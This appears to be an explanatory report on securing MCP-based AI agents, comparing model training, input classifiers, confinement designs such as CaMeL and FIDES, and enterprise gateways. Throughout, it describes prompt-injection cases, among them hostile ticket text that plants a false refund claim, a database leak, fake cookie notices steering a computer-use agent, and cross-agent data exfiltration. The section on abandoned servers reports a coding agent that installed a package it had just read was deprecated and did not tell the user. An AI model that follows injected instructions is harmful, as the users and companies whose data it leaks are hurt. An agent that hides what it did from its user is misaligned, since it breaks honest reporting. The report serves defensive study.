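| Model calls the messaging tool | Messaging server checks the recipient and the worker's rights | A message to a recipient the company doesn't allow | MUST |
| Host asks for approval | Worker reads the recipient and the full message | A wrong recipient or suspicious text that the worker notices | SHOULD |

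Pinning does not protect against a description that was already poisoned when the worker approved it. The worker might notice the problem during the first review. If not, pinning keeps the description in place, and the agent reads it in every conversation. The checks on recipients and permissions can still limit the damage.

Hostile text in the ticket also reaches the model. The specification requires the ticket server to sanitize its output. That could mean removing control characters or hidden formatting, but not the sentences that the worker wants summarised.

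If the text causes the model to try to send the summary to an address outside the company, the messaging server can block the message, but only if the company has configured it with a list of allowed recipients. The specification requires the server to have access controls, but it can't include the company's list.

If the text leads the model to look for other customers' data, the narrow ticket tool limits the damage because it accepts only a ticket number and returns only tickets that the worker may see. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration with a less restricted server, which connected an agent to a Supabase database. Researchers put hostile text in a support ticket, which led AI tools such as Cursor to expose private tables because the server had direct access to the database. The coalition blames excessive permissions and tools that could do too much. A server that could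 only fetch one permitted ticket at a time would not have exposed those tables, even if the model had followed the hostile text.

Now suppose the customer wants only to change what the summary says. Text in the ticket leads the model to write, in its message to the billing team, that the support team has already agreed to a refund. Every automatic check succeeds. The token has the right audience, the worker may read the ticket and write to the billing team, the tool descriptions haven't changed, and the message contains no forbidden address. The servers' developers haven't made a mistake they could fix.

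The worker's approval is the only remaining check. The approval box shows the full message, but the message looks like an ordinary summary. To find the false statement, the worker would have to open ticket 4182 and compare it with the message, but the worker wanted the agent to do that reading.

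## The view that the agent itself must withstand hostile text

The false refund claim in ticket 4182 passed every check because the error arose inside the agent, after the model read the customer's words and before it wrote the message. Some researchers want to make that step safe, but they disagree about how.

One approach is to train the model to give a stranger's text less authority than its user's words, and to add classifiers, usually smaller models, that flag text that looks hostile. The other is confinement, which limits what a deceived model can do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes succeed. The choice affects who does the work, because only the maker of a commercial model can fully retrain it, while any host's developer can confine it.

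### Training a model to rank instructions

A host can mark who supplied each part of the context, and OpenAI trains its models to use those marks. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's ranking of these sources, called the instruction hierarchy. The model maker's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally anything in a tool's results.

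The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can satisfy that instruction and every higher-ranked one in the same response. If the worker asks for a summary in English and the ticket contains an instruction to write it in French, the model should write it in English because the worker's instruction ranks higher.

This definition deals with conflicts, but a hostile instruction doesn't have to conflict with anything. For example, a line in the ticket asking for one extra email doesn't contradict anything the worker said. So the model must also learn that a tool's results have no authority of their own.

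OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises that pair a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with an empty space for a lower-ranking message. A second model fills the space with an attack, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the result. A short program scores the final response, because a model in training can learn to fool a language model used as a judge. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Training without these exercises made the model slightly more robust but lowered its helpfulness score from 0.77 to 0.61.

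Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44 to 100 per cent, but on a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88 to 91 per cent. The model's science and mathematics scores barely changed. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

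The best argument for training is that it can protect against attacks nobody foresaw. The exercises were simple, yet the model also improved on unfamiliar tasks and attacks. To prevent the GitHub attack with a rule, a developer has to realise that an agent might leak private code through a pull request, whereas a model that has learned not to follow instructions in bug reports doesn't need that rule.

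Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. Adding an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response against the ranking, reduced this to 7.1 per cent. The tasks resembled the training exercises, so these figures don't measure the risk for an agent that reads tickets. When the researchers trained a model as the attacker, its success rate kept rising, although more slowly against the monitored version.

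### Classifiers that look for hostile text

An input classifier checks each tool result before the main model reads it, and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. A developer can add the classifier to a host without changing the model.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four filters of this kind. The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and workplace chat. Most earlier tests had used a fixed list of hostile texts. Here, another model rewrote the text over six rounds, and was told only how often each version had worked.

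A classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded. It also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed only 44 per cent of its tasks, down from 67 per cent. A filter called DataFilter reduced task completion by only two percentage points, but 33 per cent of adapted attacks succeeded. The claim that this approach leaves agents nearly as useful is therefore more convincing for training than for filters.

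PIGuard did worst when the user left the decisions to outside text. When the user asked for something as open as "do everything on my to-do list", 54 per cent of adapted attacks succeeded, compared with 17 per cent when the user specified every detail. A filter looks for text that sounds like an instruction, but a to-do list consists of instructions, so a hostile entry can look like the others.

### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

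The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a case for confinement in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns against the comparison web developers often make between prompt injection and SQL injection.

Developers prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases through form fields, by keeping commands and data apart. Although many security professionals assume that prompt injection is much the same problem, David C thinks it may never have an equivalent solution, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training, classifiers and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction between commands and data that the technology lacks.

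David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could have fixed the Tymshare compiler, but a language model remains confusable, so developers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. Their main defence should be ordinary code that restricts the agent's actions. David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading ticket 4182 would then have only the customer's privileges. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

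SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears that companies will repeat the pattern with AI.

This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee from the model, but a weaker one against training. It does not show how often attacks succeed, and a very rare failure might be acceptable in a tool that summarises tickets. David C recommends marking untrusted text to make attacks harder, but warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

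### Meta's limit on combined powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a rule of thumb that an agent may have at most two of these three powers in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns stolen information, and also covers harmful changes such as deleted files.

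The ticket agent has all three powers, since it reads customers' text, can open the company's tickets and sends messages. It would be useless without the first two. Its developer could restrict its messages to trusted colleagues, one of the options Meta gives for an email assistant, and require the worker's approval before it messages anyone else.

This would stop the agent from sending tickets to a stranger, but not from telling the billing team about a refund that nobody agreed to. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in an agent's response, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. Meta published no test results with the rule, and the protection depends on how each developer applies it.

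MCP makes the rule harder to follow because a user can at any time add a server that gives the agent the power it lacked. Meta suggests that tool calls could declare which powers they involve, so software could enforce the rule. However, a declaration from an unknown server would be no more reliable than a tool annotation.

### How CaMeL would handle ticket 4182

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted data. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain that CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where each value came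 from and who may read it.

The worker's request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a plan to fetch ticket 4182, have the quarantined model summarise it and send the summary to the billing team.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and stores its text. It records that the text is untrusted and notes who may read it.
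3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which inherits the ticket's record because the customer's words may have influenced it.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies the company's policies. The worker named the recipient, so that value is trusted. If the billing team may read the ticket, the message goes out.

Suppose the ticket contains instructions to open other customers' tickets or write to an outside address. The instructions may completely deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool. The planning model never receives them, and the plan contains no step for either action.

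The records matter when the worker lets the ticket supply a detail. If the worker asks the app to reply to whatever address the customer gives, the plan is what the worker wanted, but an attacker can choose the recipient. The interpreter can trace the address to untrusted text, so a policy can block the call, though it would also block an honest customer's address.

A company can add CaMeL without access to a model's internals, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for businesses that can't retrain the models they use. Someone still has to write the policies, and CaMeL applies them to one call at a time, whereas the GitHub attack did its harm through a sequence of calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the order of steps in the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, it can require an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.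 In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL has to plan for everything in advance, while Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes, which suits tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. The labels follow the data, so if the agent combines two documents, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read it.

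When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model could use a quarantined model to summarise ticket 4182, then send the summary without reading it or the ticket. If the main model opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then block any consequential call, such as a payment.

Sometimes the model needs information from the text before it can continue. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, for example when checking whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes-or-no answer but can still cause the answer to be wrong.

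In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and rejected all three. One of their reasons for rejecting such cases was that the attack altered some text without changing the agent's steps or revealing anything confidential. That is reasonable in a test of FIDES's policies, but by that standard the false refund claim would not count as a successful attack.

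| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent completed | FIDES with policies completed |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent worked under the same policies and lacked FIDES's way of hiding text. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid by design. These results are from 2025, and even then the advantage over the basic agent rose from 8 to 16 per cent with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

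### What gets past confinement

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES guarantees that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person as planned.

False content can also affect which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it prepares a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice to close. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to a site of their choosing. They call this branch steering because the fake notice led the agent to a click that was already in the plan.

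Hostile tool descriptions are a more serious gap for MCP. The planning model must read the descriptions to write a plan, and Costa and colleagues explicitly assume those descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description would therefore reach the model that confinement is meant to protect. If that model copied an attacker's phone number from a description into its plan, the number could count as trusted. Hosts still need to review tool descriptions carefully at the start and pin them.

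Confinement can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three cooperating agents its own CaMeL system, without data policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database that contained hostile text. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

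The same thing could happen if the support worker's agent put its summary of ticket 4182 into a request to the billing team's agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending the request and the untrusted data separately, and letting the receiving planner read only the request. In tests on five models, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL systems and none with the new design. Both agents have to support the separation, which is harder to arrange when they belong to different companies.

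### What confinement costs

Ma and colleagues' tests allow a direct comparison of filters and confinement. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. ROPE, which several of the same researchers designed, accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: adapted attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: adapted attacks that succeeded |
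|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

With the older GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL achieved a perfect score but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. With GPT-5.4-mini, it still reduced task completion far more than Progent and ROPE did, but was no longer clearly safer. The researchers ran each test once, so differences of a point or two mean little. CaMeL's effect on task completion also varied widely between models. The share of tasks completed fell from 89.5 to 38.6 per cent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and from 70.2 to 40.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

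Some of this loss comes from poor planning. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a better planner might have succeeded. In most of the rest, CaMeL's policies blocked the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same pattern on a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. Using separate CaMeL systems lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their fix for messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers first had to add each tool's output format to its description, because CaMeL's planner writes code to handle the output before seeing it. MCP server developers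 could help by publishing output schemas.

Agents that operate a computer lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues' version kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance, because the planner had to plan for so many possible screens.

### How each side answers the other

The main objection to confinement is that it makes agents worse at completing tasks to prevent attacks that a well-trained model would resist anyway. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, confining GPT-5.5 with CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed but prevented no attacks, since none succeeded without CaMeL.

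Supporters of confinement can reply that the attacks in that benchmark didn't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that adaptive attackers deceived every leading model in larger tests. The drawbacks of confinement also shrink as planners improve, and a developer can reserve the strictest design for agents that handle money or private data.

Better planning won't remove this drawback entirely, however, because no model can plan the steps for a to-do list it hasn't read. Supporters of confinement would have a person approve those steps. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were generally the easiest to attack, which favours caution.

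The main objection to training is that it offers no guarantee, so a patient attacker can keep trying until something works. Supporters can reply that training makes each attempt less likely to succeed. In OpenAI's tests with human attackers, the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. This reduction helps a good deal against a customer who files one ticket, but much less against someone who can file thousands.

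They can also point out that confinement guarantees cover only the agent's actions, and only if someone has written the right policies. When a customer's text is written to change the summary, the main protection is the quarantined model's own resistance, so a company that uses CaMeL still benefits from a better-trained model.

Model makers supplement training with other safeguards. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI tells companies to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Meta offers a classifier for prompt injections alongside the Rule of Two, a rule it considers necessary only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks.

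Confinement could help the billing team deal with the false refund claim, though it can't prevent the claim. CaMeL's interpreter already keeps a record of where data came from, which would warn the team if the chat app and the messaging server passed it on.

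## The view that organisations running agents should control them centrally

The company in the ticket example decides which servers its staff may use and will have to answer to its customers for any leak, even though it probably didn't make the model or the chat app and may not have written the messaging server. Some security specialists therefore want organisations that run agents to set the rules for all their agents in one place.

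In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), two of whom work at PayPal, describe what happens without central control. Within a year, large organisations went from having no MCP servers to having dozens built by their own teams. Some teams required no sign-in because their server was "internal only", some shared one key among all callers, and a few used OAuth. Nobody could easily find out who had used which tool for whom. When an employee left, someone had to ask each server's team to remove that person's access. The paper reports on a gateway, now in production, that took over sign-in, records of tool use and the removal of access.

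The NSA also tells organisations to add controls that the protocol doesn't supply, but it never calls for a single gateway. It warns that security proxies that understand MCP are still immature and should be used with caution, especially with sensitive data. Microsoft does recommend a layer in front of every server to handle identity, permissions and logging, and it sells products for this purpose. Dhamsania says the NSA and Microsoft independently reached this same answer, which overstates the NSA's guidance.

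### What a gateway does with a call

In the design that Kumar and colleagues describe, a call for ticket 4182 would go through these steps:

1. The worker signs in once with a company account. The gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the client only a session identifier.
2. The model calls the ticket tool, and the client sends the call to the gateway with that identifier.
3. The gateway looks up the worker, renews the token if it has expired, and checks whether the worker's role allows the use of this tool.
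4. The gateway attaches the credential that the ticket server needs and forwards the call.
5. The ticket server verifies the credential, including its audience, and the ticket system decides whether this worker may read this ticket.
6. The result returns through the gateway, which keeps a record of who called which tool.

The gateway controls who may use a tool, but not which records they may see, because it lacks information about which department owns the ticket. Server developers must still check access to records correctly. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a cloud gateway that also checks incoming clients and signs in to servers on their behalf.

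Some older systems can't give each worker a separate identity, so the gateway has to use a service account, which belongs to a program. If the gateway used this account for anyone who could reach the tool, all those workers would gain the account's full privileges, and the gateway would be a confused deputy. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the gateway first check whether the worker may act through the account, and record both identities. Unattended programs, such as one that compiles a nightly report, can never obtain a token that represents a person.

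When an agent acts for a worker, the token can identify both, and each further agent in the chain adds its own name. Within one company, these tokens provide much of the record that Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to define.

When security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, a single query of the combined log provided the answer. The hardest part, according to the paper, was persuading each team to use the gateway. The paper reports no tests of how well the gateway withstands attacks.

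### A registry of approved servers

A gateway needs a list of the servers it should allow. A company can keep this list in a registry, which records each approved server with its owner, its tools and the data it handles.

In February 2026, Microsoft described how a server gets onto its own list. The owner declares what the server does, what data it touches and how callers authenticate. Reviewers check the server for outdated software components and for passwords embedded in its code. They also test it for tool poisoning and save a copy of its tool descriptions, which clients then use for pinning.

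A specialist reviews the text once for everybody, so the support worker doesn't have to judge it. This makes the quality of the review important. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack pattern in which a finance team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, without a separate security review. An update then changes the tool's description, and the agent starts sending summaries of unpaid invoices with its ordinary queries. Each call looks legitimate because the server is on the approved list and the analyst has permission to read the invoices. Pinning the tool's description would catch the change, which an approved list alone would miss.

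Companies also can't rely on the badges that public directories award. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* analysed 9,695 MCP servers and found that verified servers had nearly as many security issues, on average, as unverified ones. TrendAI sells security products, but the finding gives companies a reason to distrust this common shortcut whichever product they use.

### Company-managed sign-in

Under MCP's standard authorization, each user connects each server separately. A company with 500 employees and ten servers might need 5,000 approvals, and it couldn't stop someone from connecting a personal account to a work tool.

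*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that an alternative was ready for general use. It relies on the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. An administrator first allows the support department to use the ticket server. When the worker signs in to the chat app, the identity provider gives the client a signed statement of the worker's identity. The client sends this statement to the ticket server's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token. The worker doesn't see a consent page.

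The server's operator keeps some control. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, says it still issues its own limited tokens after checking the organisation's statement. The organisation can change a whole department's access in one place and keep one record of those decisions. If it closes a former employee's account, that person's client can't obtain new tokens, although existing tokens may work until they expire.

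The administrator now consents on everyone's behalf, which is reasonable for company data and probably better than asking 500 people to assess a server they know nothing about. But if the administrator approves a bad server, the whole department gets it at the next sign-in.

Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* points out that the extension controls only whether a user may reach a server. Obot sells gateways, so it has an interest in saying that companies need more, but it is right about this limit, since the procedure does not examine the calls that follow.

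Few products supported it at launch. Model Context Protocol named Okta as the first identity provider, and the first servers included those of Asana, Figma and Supabase.

### The NSA's advice to operators

The NSA recommends several measures that don't require buying a gateway, such as grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools that read public data, such as weather reports, can share a group, while tools that handle health or financial records need a separate one with stricter access. This limits what a compromised weather server can reach, but it doesn't address ticket 4182, which is confidential and also contains a stranger's text. For that, the company would have to group its tools by who writes the data as well as by who may read it.

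For outgoing traffic, the agency suggests either a proxy with a list of allowed destinations or software that looks for confidential data. A destination list would stop a compromised ticket server from sending records to an unlisted address. It would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the stolen chats were sent through WhatsApp itself.

The NSA wants a log of every call that records the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a digital fingerprint of the result. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct an incident, and monitoring software can use it to flag an unexpected tool or an odd sequence of calls. But logging exact parameters would also collect customers' names, invoices and complaints in one place, so a company that does it must guard the log as carefully as the ticket system. Microsoft leaves sensitive content out of its logs by default and masks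 what it has to keep, which makes it harder to establish what an attacker took.

Finally, the NSA says to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version, patches and known problems, and to scan the network regularly for unlisted servers. The scans should also look for servers that lack authentication, run outdated software or have open connections to the internet.

Without an inventory, old servers accumulate. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the result to "sediment", in which an agent can't tell which layer it is standing on. It recommends that companies retire their connectors in stages, the way the protocol now retires its own features.

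### MCPhantom

A study published in November 2026 found that coding agents themselves add to this problem. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs, part of a security company, examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, which its developers no longer support. They call this pattern MCPhantom.

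In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its model's training data. In the other 2 per cent, the user had asked for the old package by name. In one example, a developer wanted a server for GitHub, and the agent chose an abandoned one instead of the one GitHub itself maintains. This happened in several coding tools, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

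The researchers left out sessions without an abandoned server, so the 98 per cent figure shows where the names came from but doesn't measure how often agents choose abandoned servers. They also counted more than 17.3 million downloads of deprecated packages since July 2025, though downloads don't show how many people are affected. They found serious flaws in some of the abandoned servers, and no fixes are coming. Zorz reports no known attacks that exploit these flaws.

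Ordinary security software tends to miss these installations. A scanner that reads a project's list of dependencies won't find the server, because the agent runs it without adding it to the list. Software that monitors the computer detects a trusted program fetching a public package, which is routine in programming. Having the agent check the package first isn't enough either. In one session the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

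Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says that the developers of coding tools could refuse deprecated servers, but that all of them would have to do so. Model makers could update their models' knowledge, though Cohen considers this too expensive to be likely. An employer can act without waiting for either group by restricting what runs on its own computers. This is a strong argument for central control, but the restrictions have to be applied on the programmer's laptop. Messages between a coding agent and a local server normally stay on that laptop, so they don't reach a network gateway, and a network scan may not find the server either.

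Microsoft recognises this gap and wants to combine signals from employees' computers, code repositories and code editors into one catalogue. It also wants to block unknown servers automatically until someone has vetted them. It describes both as goals, so even a company with Microsoft's resources had not achieved them by February.

### What a gateway can't see

A gateway can inspect the call to the messaging server but not what led the model to make it, so it could accurately log the false refund claim from ticket 4182 and still let it through.

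*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much gateways help against hostile text in tools or in the data that tools return. The study ran seven widely used gateways at their default settings on simulated tasks in finance, travel and customer relations. Four gave the model a full list of tools at the start. The other three made the model look up the tools it needed, so it never read most of the tool descriptions. The table gives the average for each design.

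| Agent software and model | Full list: tasks completed | Full list: attacks that succeeded | Lookup: tasks completed | Lookup: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 60.5% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.2% | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 42.5% | 71.8% | 15.6% |

The results with GPT-5.1 make the lookup design look more secure than it is, because an agent that can't complete its user's task often can't complete the attacker's either. With GPT-5.4, the two designs completed almost the same share of tasks, and lookup still reduced successful attacks by about a third.

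Nearly all of this benefit came from reducing the success of attacks hidden in tools. With OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time with lookup and 41 to 52 per cent with a full list, depending on how many irrelevant tools the researchers added. Attacks in returned data, such as a customer's ticket, succeeded about equally often with both designs. A gateway can keep an unneeded tool description away from the model, but it has to deliver the ticket the worker asked for. Zheng and colleagues ran each test once, and their results don't show what stricter settings could achieve.

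The gateway also monitors requests only as far as the server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that the databases and services behind an MCP server can identify only the server, not the agent that started a request. The worker may appear in the gateway's log while only the ticket server appears in the database's log, so an investigator has to match the two.

### One place for every credential

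Willison values MCP partly because it lets an agent use a service without direct access to the key. A gateway extends this protection to all of a company's servers, but it has to hold their keys. In Kumar and colleagues' design, it stores users' tokens and the keys for service accounts, so an attacker who took it over could act as almost anyone. The company replaces many poorly guarded stores of credentials with one that it can guard well, but a breach of that store would do far more damage. An outage at the gateway would also stop every agent that depends on it.

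Gateways can have ordinary bugs too. The developers of LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways that Zheng and colleagues tested, were among those who released fixes after OX Security's disclosure.

A gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it. Willison sees little reason to use MCP for a coding agent with unrestricted internet access, since the agent can call other services directly. To make a gateway effective, a company has to block those other routes, which means managing its network and its employees' computers.

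A three-person firm may have nobody to control agents centrally, and a freelancer has no administrator to approve servers. Anthropic offers company-managed sign-in only on its Team and Enterprise plans. Dhamsania considers separate checks on each server adequate for a single internal tool and recommends a gateway for more than a handful of servers. But someone working alone can connect a handful of servers in an afternoon, and then depends on the host's default settings and whatever checks the servers' developers wrote.

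## Is the fault in the design or in careless implementation?

Several researchers have measured how often developers of MCP servers leave out an important check. Some blame the developers for skipping familiar precautions, while others blame MCP for making the mistake so easy.

If careless implementation is the cause, experienced teams should have far fewer flaws than beginners, and flaws should become rarer as guidance spreads. If the design is the cause, competent, unconnected teams should keep making the same mistake, and more guidance should change little.

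Counting flaws can't show whether the design or careless implementation is at fault, because either could produce a large number of them. The two causes can also combine, since an unsafe default does the most harm when developers don't think to change it. "Design" can refer to the specification, the defaults in the official libraries, or the language model's tendency to treat untrusted text as instructions, which also affects agents that don't use MCP.

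### Servers that anyone can reach

Censys, a company that scans the internet, began looking for MCP on April 24, 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses in 56 countries, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). By May 6 the count had passed 21,000. Much of that increase may come from the scanners finding servers that already existed, and Censys warned that the early numbers would change quickly.

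A server that anyone can reach is not necessarily vulnerable. A public weather service is meant to be open, and a server that rejects every caller without a valid token still appears in the count. An earlier survey by the security company Bitsight looked only for exposed MCP servers with no authorization and found roughly 1,000 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The two companies counted different things, so their figures don't form a trend.

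Padilla went further and tested live servers. In four rounds between July 15 and July 24, 2026, Padilla collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses at a time from eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and MCP directories. In all, 640 different servers responded as MCP servers should. Padilla probed 414 of them with an automated program and confirmed 68 reportable vulnerabilities by hand.

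Of the 414 servers tested, 380, or 91.8 per cent, did not use OAuth, but some of these required a fixed token or another kind of key. In the one round for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 per cent, let callers use tools without any credential.

The sample also over-represents open servers, because Padilla excluded those that refused the first probes, for example by immediately denying access. A well-protected server should refuse unknown clients in this way. The share of all MCP servers on the internet that lack OAuth is therefore probably lower than 91.8 per cent, though nobody can tell by how much.

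Padilla calls the lack of authentication structural. MCP's designers first expected servers to run on the user's own computer, where the operating system keeps other people out. Support for network connections came later, and the quickest way to create a networked server still left out authentication. Padilla compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two data-storage programs that originally accepted network connections without a password, so a great many installations later needed fixing.

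This is good evidence that the defaults are at fault, and Langflow's automatic login caused the same kind of problem. It is weaker evidence against the specification, because a library's maintainers could require authentication without changing any of the protocol's messages.

Another of Padilla's results fits the carelessness explanation better. Of the 464 servers that responded on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that many were experiments or temporary test versions that nobody had reviewed for security. Beginners' experiments would often lack protection under any protocol. A scan of the public internet also misses the servers inside company networks, where much of the valuable data is.

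### Flaws in published code

Other researchers examine developers' published code. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) started with 13,875 records of MCP servers and kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. Many of these would not start or needed an account with an outside service, leaving 273 that the researchers could run properly.

Their program, ToFu, uses a language model to work out from a tool's description what each argument means, such as a file path or a web address. It then sends the tool hostile values for a minute and checks whether the tool behaves as described. If a tool is supposed to open files only in one folder, opening a file elsewhere counts as a flaw, even when the tool returns a normal result. Ordinary code makes this judgement, so the language model can't invent a flaw.

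ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, discarded 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, and confirmed 253 flaws in 118 servers, or 43 per cent of those tested.

These flaws vary widely in seriousness. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, which matters mainly if another program later shows it in a web page. Another 58 let a caller insert misleading entries into a log. The 64 flaws that let a caller reach files outside the intended folder are more worrying. Only seven involved server-side request forgery (SSRF), and three let a caller run commands.

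The researchers also ran five other analysis programs on the same 273 servers. CodeQL, a general code scanner, flagged 95 servers, and the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. VIPER-MCP, which uses an agent to test suspected attacks, confirmed a working attack on only 11 servers, or 4 per cent, though it looks for just three kinds of flaw. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* similarly estimates that between 3.1 and 8.6 per cent of more than 19,000 code repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability. It may therefore be that nearly half of these servers break a rule implied by their own descriptions, but that an attacker could seriously exploit only a small share.

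Surveys disagree most about SSRF. The security company CloudSEK cites an earlier survey by another company, BlueRock Security, which examined more than 7,000 servers.

| Survey | Servers | Basis for the count | Servers with SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, as reported by CloudSEK | More than 7,000 | BlueRock's own analysis | 36.7% |
| Padilla | 414 | Automated probes of live servers | 7.0% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Flaws that the researchers reproduced | At most 2.6% |

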